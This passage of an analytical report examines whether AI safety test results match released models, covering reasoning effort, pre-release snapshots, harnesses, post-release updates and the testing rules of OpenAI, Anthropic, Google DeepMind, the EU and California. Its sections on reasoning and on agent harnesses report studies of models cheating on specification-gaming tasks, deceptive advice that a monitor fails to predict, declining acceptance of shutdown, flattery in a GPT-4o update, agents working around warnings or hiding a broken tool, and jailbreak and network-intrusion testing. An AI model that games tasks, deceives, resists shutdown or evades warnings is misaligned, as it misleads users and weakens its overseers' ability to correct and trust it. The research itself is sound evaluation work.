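Two studies reached different conclusions. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that higher reasoning effort increased refusals of harmful requests but did not eliminate unsafe answers. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found little benefit from thinking in four open-weight models, the largest of which was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The researchers sent each model 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts, each 32 times with thinking and 32 times without, and recorded whether the model refused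 each prompt more than half the time.

Thinking did not change the outcome for 70% to 97% of the prompts. With thinking on, gpt-oss-20b refused more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts, and the other three models complied with more of both, so no model improved on both kinds of prompt.

Ri and colleagues also examined when the models decided whether to refuse. A simple classifier could predict refusal from a model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning, with up to 88% accuracy after adjusting for the balance of refusals and compliance. The researchers then cut the reasoning off after the first 20% and generated eight answers from that point. They measured disagreement as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of refusals, so an even split scores 1. The average was below 0.2, the score a prompt gets when about 95% of its answers agree. Most of the reasoning therefore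 came after the decision was nearly fixed.

The results conflict with OpenAI's partly because the two studies measured different things. OpenAI's experiment with human attackers measured only how easily the model gave in, so a model that refuses more of all requests when it thinks would count as safer. Ri and colleagues also counted harmless requests that the model wrongly refused, which shows the drawback of refusing more. The type of task matters too, because the model can check its answer against a clear rule but has no such check for a borderline request. Ri and colleagues also tested models of moderate size, and larger commercial models may use their reasoning better.

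These results give some support to OpenAI's choice of the lowest setting for jailbreak tests. In the human trial, the lowest setting was the weakest, so testing there gave a cautious estimate of safety. But three of the four models tested by Ri and colleagues complied more when reasoning was turned on, so testing such a model at the lowest setting would make it look safer than it is at higher settings.

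### Does more thinking make a model behave better on its own?

The evidence on honesty is fairly encouraging. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families dilemmas in which being honest had a downside. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and that person would lose a raise by correcting the mistake. The models chose between an honest and a deceptive option, either immediately or after 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning. They favored honesty about 80% of the time without reasoning, more often with it, and generally more often still as the reasoning got longer.

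Rewording the question or adding random noise to a model's internal activity changed deceptive answers much more often than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that deceptive answers are less stable, so a long chain of thought tends to lead away from them. The arguments in the chain of thought do not seem to explain the shift toward honesty. However, the study measured what a model recommends, and a model that recommends honesty may still mislead a user when its own task is going badly.

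The study also suggests a limit to monitoring. Another model read the reasoning up to the point where it revealed the decision, an average of nearly 1,000 words, and tried to predict the choice. It correctly predicted about 97% of the honest choices but only 53% of the deceptive ones, about as good as guessing. Longer reasoning may help a monitor catch destructive actions, as OpenAI found, but it may not help the monitor predict deceptive advice.

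Results are less favorable when models can gain by cheating. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight tasks that a model can score well on in unintended ways. In one, the model must summarize several articles, but one file is empty, and an invented summary passes the automatic check. All six models that they tested at both low and high reasoning effort, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, cheated more at high effort.

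For three of the six models, the difference was within the margin of error. If effort had no effect and the models were independent, all six differences would point this way about 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶), so chance probably doesn't explain the overall pattern. But every model cheated less with more effort on at least one task. On a task about meeting a sales quota, the Claude models cheated less with more effort, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more.

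The two Claude models cheated most, or tied for most, with thinking switched off. They cheated less with a little thinking than with none or a lot. A developer that tested such a model only at low effort would miss the worse results at lower and higher settings.

In the same study, training affected cheating more than reasoning effort did. In four pairs of open-weight models, the version trained to reason with reinforcement learning cheated 32% to 170% more often than the version before that training.

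*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested whether agents would leave code alone when asked to fix a bug that did not exist. Reasoning effort made no significant difference. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Changing the wording of the prompt had a larger effect than changing the effort setting. This is weak evidence against OpenAI's suspicion about Sol, because GPT-5.4 mini is an older, smaller model and OpenAI's concern was persistence in long tasks.

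People often cite an older result from Gema and colleagues as a warning about long reasoning. They asked models from 2025 how they felt about being switched off, for instance to make way for a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at about 71% to 72% for DeepSeek R1.

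The drop for Sonnet 4 is large, but the researchers singled out this task because its trends were clear. Most of their other safety tasks showed flat or noisy results, and with 15 tasks and several models, a few trends could appear by chance. The questions also measured the model's self-reports. The study did not test whether Sonnet 4 would resist being switched off, and the model often added that it didn't know whether its reluctance was real.

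### Does maximum effort show the most a model can do?

Models usually do best on average at maximum effort, as OpenAI's rule for capability tests assumes, but not on every task. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) finds, across eight models and four benchmarks, that higher effort often raises the overall success rate but makes models fail some tasks they solve at lower effort. An agent may switch strategies when it thinks more, and the new strategy may fail.

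A developer that wants an upper limit on a model's ability should count a task as solved if the model solves it at any reasoning setting. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 hacking challenges at medium effort and 60 at maximum, with 45 solved at both. An attacker who tries both settings can solve 65. Testing only at maximum effort would also have understated Fable 5's ability in Anthropic's corrected Vending-Bench result, where it did better at high effort.

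Longer reasoning can make models less accurate when a question contains irrelevant information. Gema and colleagues added unrelated mathematics to simple questions, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no thinking, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. The researchers designed these questions to cause errors, and the same models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests.

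The introduction to OpenAI's August card calls maximum effort a way to get an upper bound, while a later section calls the capability evaluations "a lower bound for potential capabilities". These descriptions can both be true, because maximum effort may be the best available setting, but a better harness, further training or a longer run could still produce a higher score.

The length of the run matters most in cyberattacks, because an agent can keep working for hours at any effort setting. The effort setting controls how much the model thinks at each step, while the token budget limits the whole attempt. GPT-5.5's performance, for example, was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

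The published results don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol's safety results change with the reasoning setting. In AISI's tests, Sol broke into one simulated network in 7 of 10 attempts. On another called Doing Life, which has more defenses, it reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished. OpenAI reports these results without giving a token budget, so a reader can't tell whether Sol lacked the skill for the last two steps or ran out of tokens.

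## Is the tested version the one that users get?

Test results can describe a model that customers never use, even when the developer chose the right size and effort level. The tested snapshot may be older than the release, or the testers may have switched off the filters. The developer may also have updated the model after testing, or put it in a different harness. These differences are often small, but readers can judge them only if they know which version each result describes.

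### The o1 system card

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024. On several tests in the system card, o1 did worse than o1-preview, the trial version from three months earlier. The chip analyst Dylan Patel suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too much or shortened its thinking. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said instead that OpenAI had run some of the tests, including those for dangerous capabilities, on an earlier snapshot that was worse at following instructions.

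OpenAI later added a section to the card that named two snapshots, a near-final one and the one it released on December 5. It had tested how the released snapshot handled harmful requests and jailbreaks, but it had tested for dangerous capabilities on the near-final one. The outside red-teamers had also used the near-final snapshot. OpenAI argued that results from that snapshot still applied because later training had only improved how the model followed instructions and formats.

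In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), Mowshowitz called the mismatch between the tested and released versions unacceptable. He had finished a first draft of his review before he realized that many of the scores came from a different snapshot, and he couldn't tell whether any of them covered o1 pro, the premium mode. His title exaggerates, since part of the card did describe the released model. His objection to the dangerous-capability tests is stronger, because OpenAI ran them on a version that one of its employees considered weaker than the release.

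A model can score considerably higher on capability tests by following instructions better. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures in its tests of o1 were probably spurious, for instance because the model used its tools incorrectly. If a model failed 60 of 100 tasks and 42 of those failures were spurious, fixing half of those 42 would raise its score from 40% to 61%, even though the model would know no more about biology or hacking.

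Roon argued in defense that fast progress forced OpenAI to write these cards more often, and that the tests were meant to certify safety, not to advertise ability. But certifying safety requires testing the released model or one at least as capable.

### Why outside testers get pre-release snapshots

Outside tests take days or weeks, and the developer usually keeps training the model in the meantime. Because the developer needs the findings before it decides whether to release the model, testers who wait for the final version may finish too late. If they start earlier, they may be testing a model that is still changing.

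In its published principles, SecureBio asks developers for a model snapshot as close as possible to the one users will get, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for versions without filters or safety training. SecureBio promises to disclose which configurations it had, and when, and to tell readers if its access was insufficient.

For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI gave different outside testers different versions.

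| Outside tester | Version of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| SecureBio | Two pre-release snapshots, biology filters off |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | "Representative" launch snapshot, and one with reduced refusals |
| UK AISI | "Representative" launch snapshot, and one with reduced refusals |
| Apollo Research | "Representative" snapshot of the final model, compared with an earlier one |

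The word "representative" does not specify how much the model changed afterward. Some of the comparison models were also pre-release snapshots. Apollo found that 22.1% of GPT-5.5's samples included a suspicion of being in an alignment test, up from 17.3% for a pre-release snapshot of GPT-5.4. Part of that increase may come from changes made to either model before its release.

SecureBio had access to the two snapshots from April 2 to April 9. OpenAI published the system card on April 23, acknowledging that the snapshots "differ slightly from the deployed model" and saying that SecureBio planned to repeat the evaluations on the deployed model and report any differences as needed. SecureBio does not appear to have published results from a rerun. It may have repeated the tests and found nothing worth reporting, or it may not have repeated them.

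SecureBio's later *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives weak evidence that the deployed GPT-5.5 was better than the April snapshot. Sol scored 68% on World-Class Bio, a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. That was about nine points above GPT-5.5, which puts GPT-5.5 at about 59%, compared with 53.2% for the April snapshot. Refusals can't explain the whole gap, because the snapshot refused only 4.9% of the questions, and leaving those out would raise its score to at most 55.9%. But SecureBio's summary doesn't specify which version of GPT-5.5 was used for the comparison, or in what harness, so the gap may not come from changes to the model.

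SecureBio measured GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities before release, with the filters off, and tested its safeguards after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group. This division was useful because a limited release lets testers examine the real safeguards before most users get the model. Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of harmless ones, while the best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. SecureBio had given GPT-5.5 the same test in April, but the filters were off, so it could not draw a clear conclusion about refusals in the product.

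UK AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview show how much two snapshots of one model can differ. AISI gave the first snapshot ten tries at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and it completed three. A newer snapshot completed six out of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, two equally good snapshots would produce a gap at least this large in the newer one's favor about 18% of the time. A second simulation, of an industrial control system, provides better evidence of a real improvement, because the newer snapshot completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and no earlier model had completed it at all.

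The article on Mythos also reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on the corporate network, more than in either of OpenAI's cards. A reader would need the snapshot, the token budget and the date of each test to know whether the model or the setup had changed.

### What tests with the safeguards off can show

In November 2026, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, and nobody deliberately added a way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model broke in on all 12 runs. Its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

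AISI ran these tests from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17, so the weights had little time to change. The safeguards differ much more. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't apply when the cyber safeguards are on, as they are for the public.

A user's chance of carrying out such an attack with the product is roughly the chance of getting past the safeguards multiplied by the chance that the model then succeeds. AISI measured only the second. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which is hard to reconcile with a true success rate below about 78%. The overall chance per attempt would be at most 1% if the safeguards let through one attempt in 100, but between about 39% and 50% if they let through half. Zero Energy can't show which of these is closer to the truth.

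The second number matters on its own when someone, such as a thief with a copy of the weights, doesn't face the full safeguards. Approved defenders and OpenAI's own staff may work with fewer restrictions as well. The result also supports OpenAI's Critical rating, because that rating concerns what the model can do. However, the result may overstate the danger to a well-run company, since AISI's test network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

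Versions without safeguards can also cause problems before users get the product. A security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, occurred while OpenAI had its production safeguards switched off for testing. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that its safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, a test of the product would have missed this danger inside the company.

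### Updates under an unchanged name

Developers also change models after release, often without changing the name that users see. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later.

In a post that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update's scores on offline tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery among its release checks and released the update.

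OpenAI thought that several changes had together caused the problem by weakening the reward that had limited flattery. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Repeating the old tests could not have caught the problem, because none of them measured flattery. A developer that updates a model therefore also needs tests for whatever the new training might have changed.

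Later updates changed scores that OpenAI did measure. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model until August 2026, in May and again in June. The table shows how often each version's answers to deliberately difficult prompts complied with OpenAI's policies.

| Type of request | First version | May update | June update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, in long conversations | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% |
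| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| Sexual content | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9% | 99.1% | 93.9% |

Most of these changes were improvements, but not all. The failure rate on sexual content involving minors fell from 17.1% to 0.9% in May, then rose to 6.1% in June. OpenAI doesn't give a margin of error for these scores, so chance may account for some of the increase. The first version's results would have left a reader far too pessimistic about the later versions, though May's might have left them too optimistic about the June version.

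On August 6, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex kept the July versions, so a subscriber could use two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day. OpenAI added the month to each name in the new system card to distinguish them.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | July version | August version |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing proteins that bind to a target (Critical at 30%) | 7.6% | 5.3% |
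| Designing DNA sequences (Critical at 90%) | 13.7% | 12.6% |
| Predicting how virus shells package (Critical at 0.600) | 0.529 | Not run |
| Safe answers to dual-use biology requests | 91.1% | 94.5% |
| Safe answers on cybersecurity, production data | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| Safe answers on cybersecurity, synthetic data | 99.8% | 98.2% |

The two versions scored about the same on the biology tests that OpenAI repeated. In cybersecurity, the August version gave fewer unsafe answers on production data but more on synthetic data, where the rate rose from 0.2% to 1.8%. A single summary score could have hidden both changes.

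OpenAI skipped the virus-shell test on the August version because its rule counts a model as Critical only if it passes the threshold on at least two of the three tests, and this version had already stayed below it on two. The decision follows the rule, but it left out the test on which an update was most likely to push Sol over the threshold. The July version had reached 88% of the threshold on virus shells, compared with about 25% on protein binding and 15% on DNA design.

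For cybersecurity, OpenAI tested near-final snapshots of the August models and said it had added no training designed to advance cyber capabilities between those snapshots and the release. OpenAI made a similar argument about o1, but this time it disclosed the snapshots and its reasons in the card itself. The argument still has a weakness, because training meant to improve ordinary coding can also make a model better at hacking.

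OpenAI did not repeat July's tests for overstepping and cheating. This omission matters less because those problems mainly concern agents, and OpenAI's agent products kept the July versions. But if OpenAI later moved the August version of Sol into Codex, the July results would be a poor guide to its behavior there.

### The same weights in a new harness

OpenAI's dots agents run on GPT-6 Astra with unchanged weights, but a time-budget setting guides how long they keep working. According to the Astra card, OpenAI therefore repeated some tests on the agents, designed others for long-running work, and used Astra's results for the rest.

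OpenAI first repeated five alignment tests with simulated deadlines of up to a year, giving Astra a clock and a way to wait. The deadlines made little difference. Astra kept trying to get around a warning in 15.0% to 17.2% of runs, compared with 17.4% without a deadline at maximum reasoning effort. It failed to mention a broken search tool in 2.5% to 3.3% of cases, up from 1.6%. OpenAI reports running only one of the five tests, the one with the automated reviewer, in the dots harness as well, so the other four show the effect of a time budget but not of the harness.

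OpenAI ran the following tests on dots themselves.

| Test | Result for dots |
|---|---|
| 16,600 malicious emails, spread over 100 runs | No successful attack |
| 2,638 attempts to refine a malicious email | No successful attack |
| Difficult workplace tasks | Severe misbehavior in 0.84% |
| Message board with improper instructions | No contact with the board |
| Misleading hints about what to do next | No misbehavior in 151 tasks |
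| Permission or scope changed partway through a task | 45 of 49 passed |
| Chain with 5 intervening tasks | 8.6% flagged |
| Chain with 10 intervening tasks | 19.7% flagged |

The message-board result suggests that the harness can improve behavior. In OpenAI's comparison of the GPT-6 family, Astra tried to communicate through the board in 27% of runs. A dot never did, probably in part because its instructions restrict contact with outside agents unless the user asks for it. The workplace result was also slightly better for dots than in Codex. But OpenAI gave dots a different policy on when to ask for confirmation, and that policy had higher priority in the harness, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the policy and persistence.

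Human red-teamers found weaknesses that the automated email attacks did not. In their first tests, dots sometimes handled sensitive information poorly or failed to ask for confirmation when they should have. OpenAI then changed the confirmation policy, which fixed the problems in the selected scenarios it retested. Some attacks still worked, but they typically needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

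The chained tasks showed the clearest risk of long-running work. Each chain had a first task, 5 or 10 related tasks and a final task, all in the same environment. The dot's permissions often changed between tasks without notice, so it had to infer them from records and context. The flagged cases were all of moderate severity, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one or editing a shared document.

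More tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake, but that may not explain the whole increase. If every task carried the same independent risk, a rate of 8.6% over 7 tasks would imply about 1.3% per task and about 14% over 12 tasks, less than the 19.7% that OpenAI observed. Each task may therefore become riskier as the history before it grows, although OpenAI doesn't give the number of chains and chance could account for the difference. Giving the model an explicit reasoning budget reduced the rate in the longer chains.

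A dot can handle far more than 12 tasks for the same user. If the risk of a violation stayed at 1.3% per task, about 47% of chains would contain one after 50 tasks, and more would if the risk kept growing. Ordinary chains should have fewer violations because OpenAI designed the test chains to be confusing, but a test of 12 tasks is still weak evidence about an agent that works for months.

OpenAI also checked that Astra's misuse filters worked in the new harness. The filters blocked 92% of exploit development and red-teaming in both Codex and dots, and they blocked 85% of high-risk cyber activity in Codex and 87.5% in dots. This comparison takes little work and supports applying the other safeguard results to the new harness. OpenAI could repeat it whenever it puts an existing model into a new product.

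Dots inherited Astra's capability ratings without new tests. As with Astra Pro, this matters more in biology than in cybersecurity, where Astra is already at the highest level. OpenAI's own harness greatly raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, so the same weights can perform better in a different harness. A dot can delegate to sub-agents and keep working on a problem for much longer than an ordinary chat session. OpenAI would have to repeat the Critical biology tests in the dots harness to learn whether these advantages increase its capability in biology.

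## What do laws and company policies require for each version?

None of the main laws or company policies requires a developer to run every safety test on every version. They generally call for a full assessment of a new flagship model and let the developer judge whether a smaller model, a premium mode or an update differs enough to need a separate assessment. The European Union sets conditions for that judgment, while California lets each large developer write its own conditions.

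### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to "any new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks at that threshold. A Safeguards Report is an internal document on how OpenAI protects against a risk and how well the protections work. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on each covered model before release, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

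OpenAI's rule for updates and distilled models is hard to apply without some testing, because the company has to measure a model to learn whether it is unexpectedly capable. General benchmarks would reveal a broad improvement but could miss one confined to biology.

OpenAI lets some results carry over from one model to another. If it has judged a model to be below High, versions that it distills, fine-tunes or quantizes from that model ordinarily need no extra safety measures. This rule no longer applies to biology or cybersecurity in the GPT-6 family, because the flagship is not below High in either. If the existing Safeguards Report covers High-level biology risks, a small model needs a new biology assessment only if it might reach Critical. But a report on one model's safeguards may not fit a model with different filters, such as Luna.

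OpenAI intends its capability tests to use "the highest-capability tier of system settings". Taken literally, that means testing Pro whenever it is the strongest setting, which is stricter than OpenAI's usual practice of relying on proxy results for Pro.

OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments" but doesn't define the term.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms, more than doubled. The April 2025 version relies on judgment instead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained at the time that OpenAI had also stopped requiring tests of fine-tuned versions without including this in its list of changes. The 2025 version gives releasing a model's weights as an example of when tests should include fine-tuning.

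OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, said that the company would "evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra Critical, using the same two conditions for that level as the 2025 text.

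### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on July 8, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic offers to the public on a given date and includes capability and alignment evaluations for each one. Anthropic may analyze similar models together, "with appropriate justification for any such groupings".

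A small model must therefore appear in a Risk Report, but not necessarily at release. A report's coverage date can be up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date might not appear in a report for about seven months. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner if a new public model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. A Haiku model would rarely meet that condition while stronger Claude models exist. Anthropic also publishes a system card for each tier, which this policy does not require.

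From October 2024, Anthropic had to repeat its comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from later training. Doubling both training compute and algorithmic efficiency would have met the compute threshold. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised the rule for separate analyses in May, according to Anthropic (2026). The new wording can cover a model that improves greatly with little extra compute, but it has no numerical threshold for outsiders to check. Anthropic does commit to a roughly yearly outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures.

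### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a "new frontier AI model", though low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, may be exempt. For later versions, the company decides whether it has made a "substantial modification". It repeats the full assessment only if the version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" that could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To judge this, it considers the version's origin, size and general benchmark scores after further training, and it may run short forms of its dangerous-capability tests.

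The current version, 3.1, dates from April 2026 and added a glossary, under which two versions are one model if most of their underlying ability comes from "the same foundational training run". This matters for Gemini Flash because each recent card names an earlier model as its base. If 3.8 Flash and 3 Pro go back to the same training run, they are versions of one model, and 3.8 Flash needs a full assessment only if Google finds a material increase.

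A small model with its own training run is a new model. But the automatic assessment applies only to frontier models, whose general abilities are close to or exceed those of Google's other models. A small model could therefore go without the automatic assessment whether or not it has its own training run, although Google may still run the lighter check on it.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework doesn't require the company to publish a model card. It says Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Google's practice of writing one detailed report per model family is separate from this policy.

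| Policy | What triggers a new assessment | What the company must publish | When results carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address | Results for "major deployments" | Ordinarily, from a parent model below High |
| Anthropic | The regular report, or a "significantly more capable" model | Risk Reports, with some redactions | Between similar models, with a justification |
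| Google DeepMind | A new frontier model or a "substantial modification" | No fixed requirement | Between versions without a material increase in capability |

When deciding whether to reassess a model already on the market, all three companies mainly look for greater capability. An update that made a model easier to jailbreak or more willing to cheat, but no more capable, would not clearly trigger a new assessment under any of the policies. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users was a behavioral change of this kind.

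### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training has used more than 10^25 operations. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

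Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training. Anything the same developer later builds on that run counts as the same model. An update or a premium mode is therefore normally part of an existing model, while a small model with its own pre-training run is a new one.

For a new model with systemic risk, a developer that follows the Code carries out a full risk assessment and sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The requirements are lighter if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This status depends on three main conditions:

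- the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk;
- the developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, behavior or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk.

The reference model must normally have completed the Code's full assessment itself, and the developer must know it well. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the reference model usually comes from the same developer, because developers seldom know enough about a competitor's model.

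A developer has to establish the status separately for each risk. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, might qualify for manipulation, where it matched Gemini 3 Pro, but would have trouble qualifying for risks that depend on AI research ability, where it improved.

The third condition matters most for small models. A developer that looked only at benchmark scores could call a model like GPT-6 Luna about as safe as Astra and overlook its weaker resistance to biology jailbreaks.

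A model with this status does not need independent outside evaluators. The developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A developer can therefore follow the Code while outsiders test only its flagship, provided the smaller models meet the conditions.

The Code also requires a developer to update its Model Report after release if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Examples include further training, new tools and more computing for each answer. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model to users.

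The developer also has to update the reports on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements, lists three:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

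As OpenAI words it, the first exception concerns only capabilities, so a model that has started to cheat more often could still qualify. The six-month deadline may also rarely matter for OpenAI's flagships, since GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra after 75 days.

Developers must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, so the AI Office could still reject a developer's claim that two models are similar. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025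 into compliance.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026, as TensorFeed reports. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions.

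Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They can put all of this in a system card.

The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but a large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as that framework in California, but its section on updating reports sets out conditions only for models subject to the EU's rules. Under the framework, when OpenAI releases an updated model, it may run "lighter-touch" evaluations to decide whether the report needs an update. A customer can't tell from this how large a change must be to require a report.

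SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular tests either. A developer summarizes the assessments it made under its own framework, so if that framework allows proxy results, the law generally does too. But the developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The conditions that trigger an evaluation under a company's framework are therefore legally binding in California. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, while the EU's maximum fine for a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would be $1.5 billion.

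New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought its duties close to California's. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 expressly included models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The amended act appears to have replaced this rule with a definition like California's, which doesn't mention distillation.

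### Federal access before release

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government has not made clear which versions this covers. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

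Government action on two releases has affected filtered and smaller versions, but this doesn't show that officials tested each one. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5, the version with strong public safeguards. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and that limited preview included Terra and Luna as well as Sol.

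### How the rules would apply to one release

Suppose a developer with annual revenue above $500 million has signed the EU Code. It releases a flagship with 500 billion weights, trained on 50 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, or 1.5 × 10^26 in total, which is above both legal thresholds. On the same day, it releases a small model distilled from the flagship and a premium mode that makes 16 attempts in parallel. Three months later, it updates the flagship with more training in coding. The table applies each company policy as if this developer had adopted it.

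| Rule | Flagship | Small distilled model | Premium mode | Later update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Automated tests before release | Tests if its capability is unexpectedly high | Tests should use the highest settings, but no separate result required | Tests if the gain is unexpectedly large |
| Anthropic's policy | Early analysis if significantly more capable | Next Risk Report, possibly in a group | Silent | Next Risk Report, possibly in a group |
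| Google DeepMind's policy | Full assessment before release | Depends on its training run and whether it is a frontier model | Tests should use appropriate computing, but no separate result required | Full assessment after a material increase |
| EU Code | Full assessment and Model Report | Depends on training compute, lighter if similarly safe | New assessment if it materially undermines the old one | New assessment if it materially undermines the old one |
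| SB 53 | Transparency report | Transparency report only if above 10^26 operations | Unclear | Transparency report if "substantially modified" |

From January 2027, New York's requirements should be much the same as those of SB 53.

The flagship is easy to classify, but the small model's classification can depend on how the developer made it. If the small model has 30 billion weights and trains on 20 trillion tokens, its training takes 3.6 × 10^24 operations, below both legal thresholds. But the Commission's guidelines also count computing that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. If the small model learns from the flagship's next-token probabilities for all 20 trillion tokens, producing them takes another 2 × 10^25 operations, at about two operations per flagship weight per token. The small model would exceed the EU threshold if the AI Office counted those operations as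 part of its training.

The small distilled model would still be below California's threshold. SB 53 counts the computing a developer uses to modify an earlier model, but doesn't specify whether distillation is a modification of the teacher. A developer that made the small model by pruning the flagship's weights would have a weaker case for leaving out the computing used to train the flagship.

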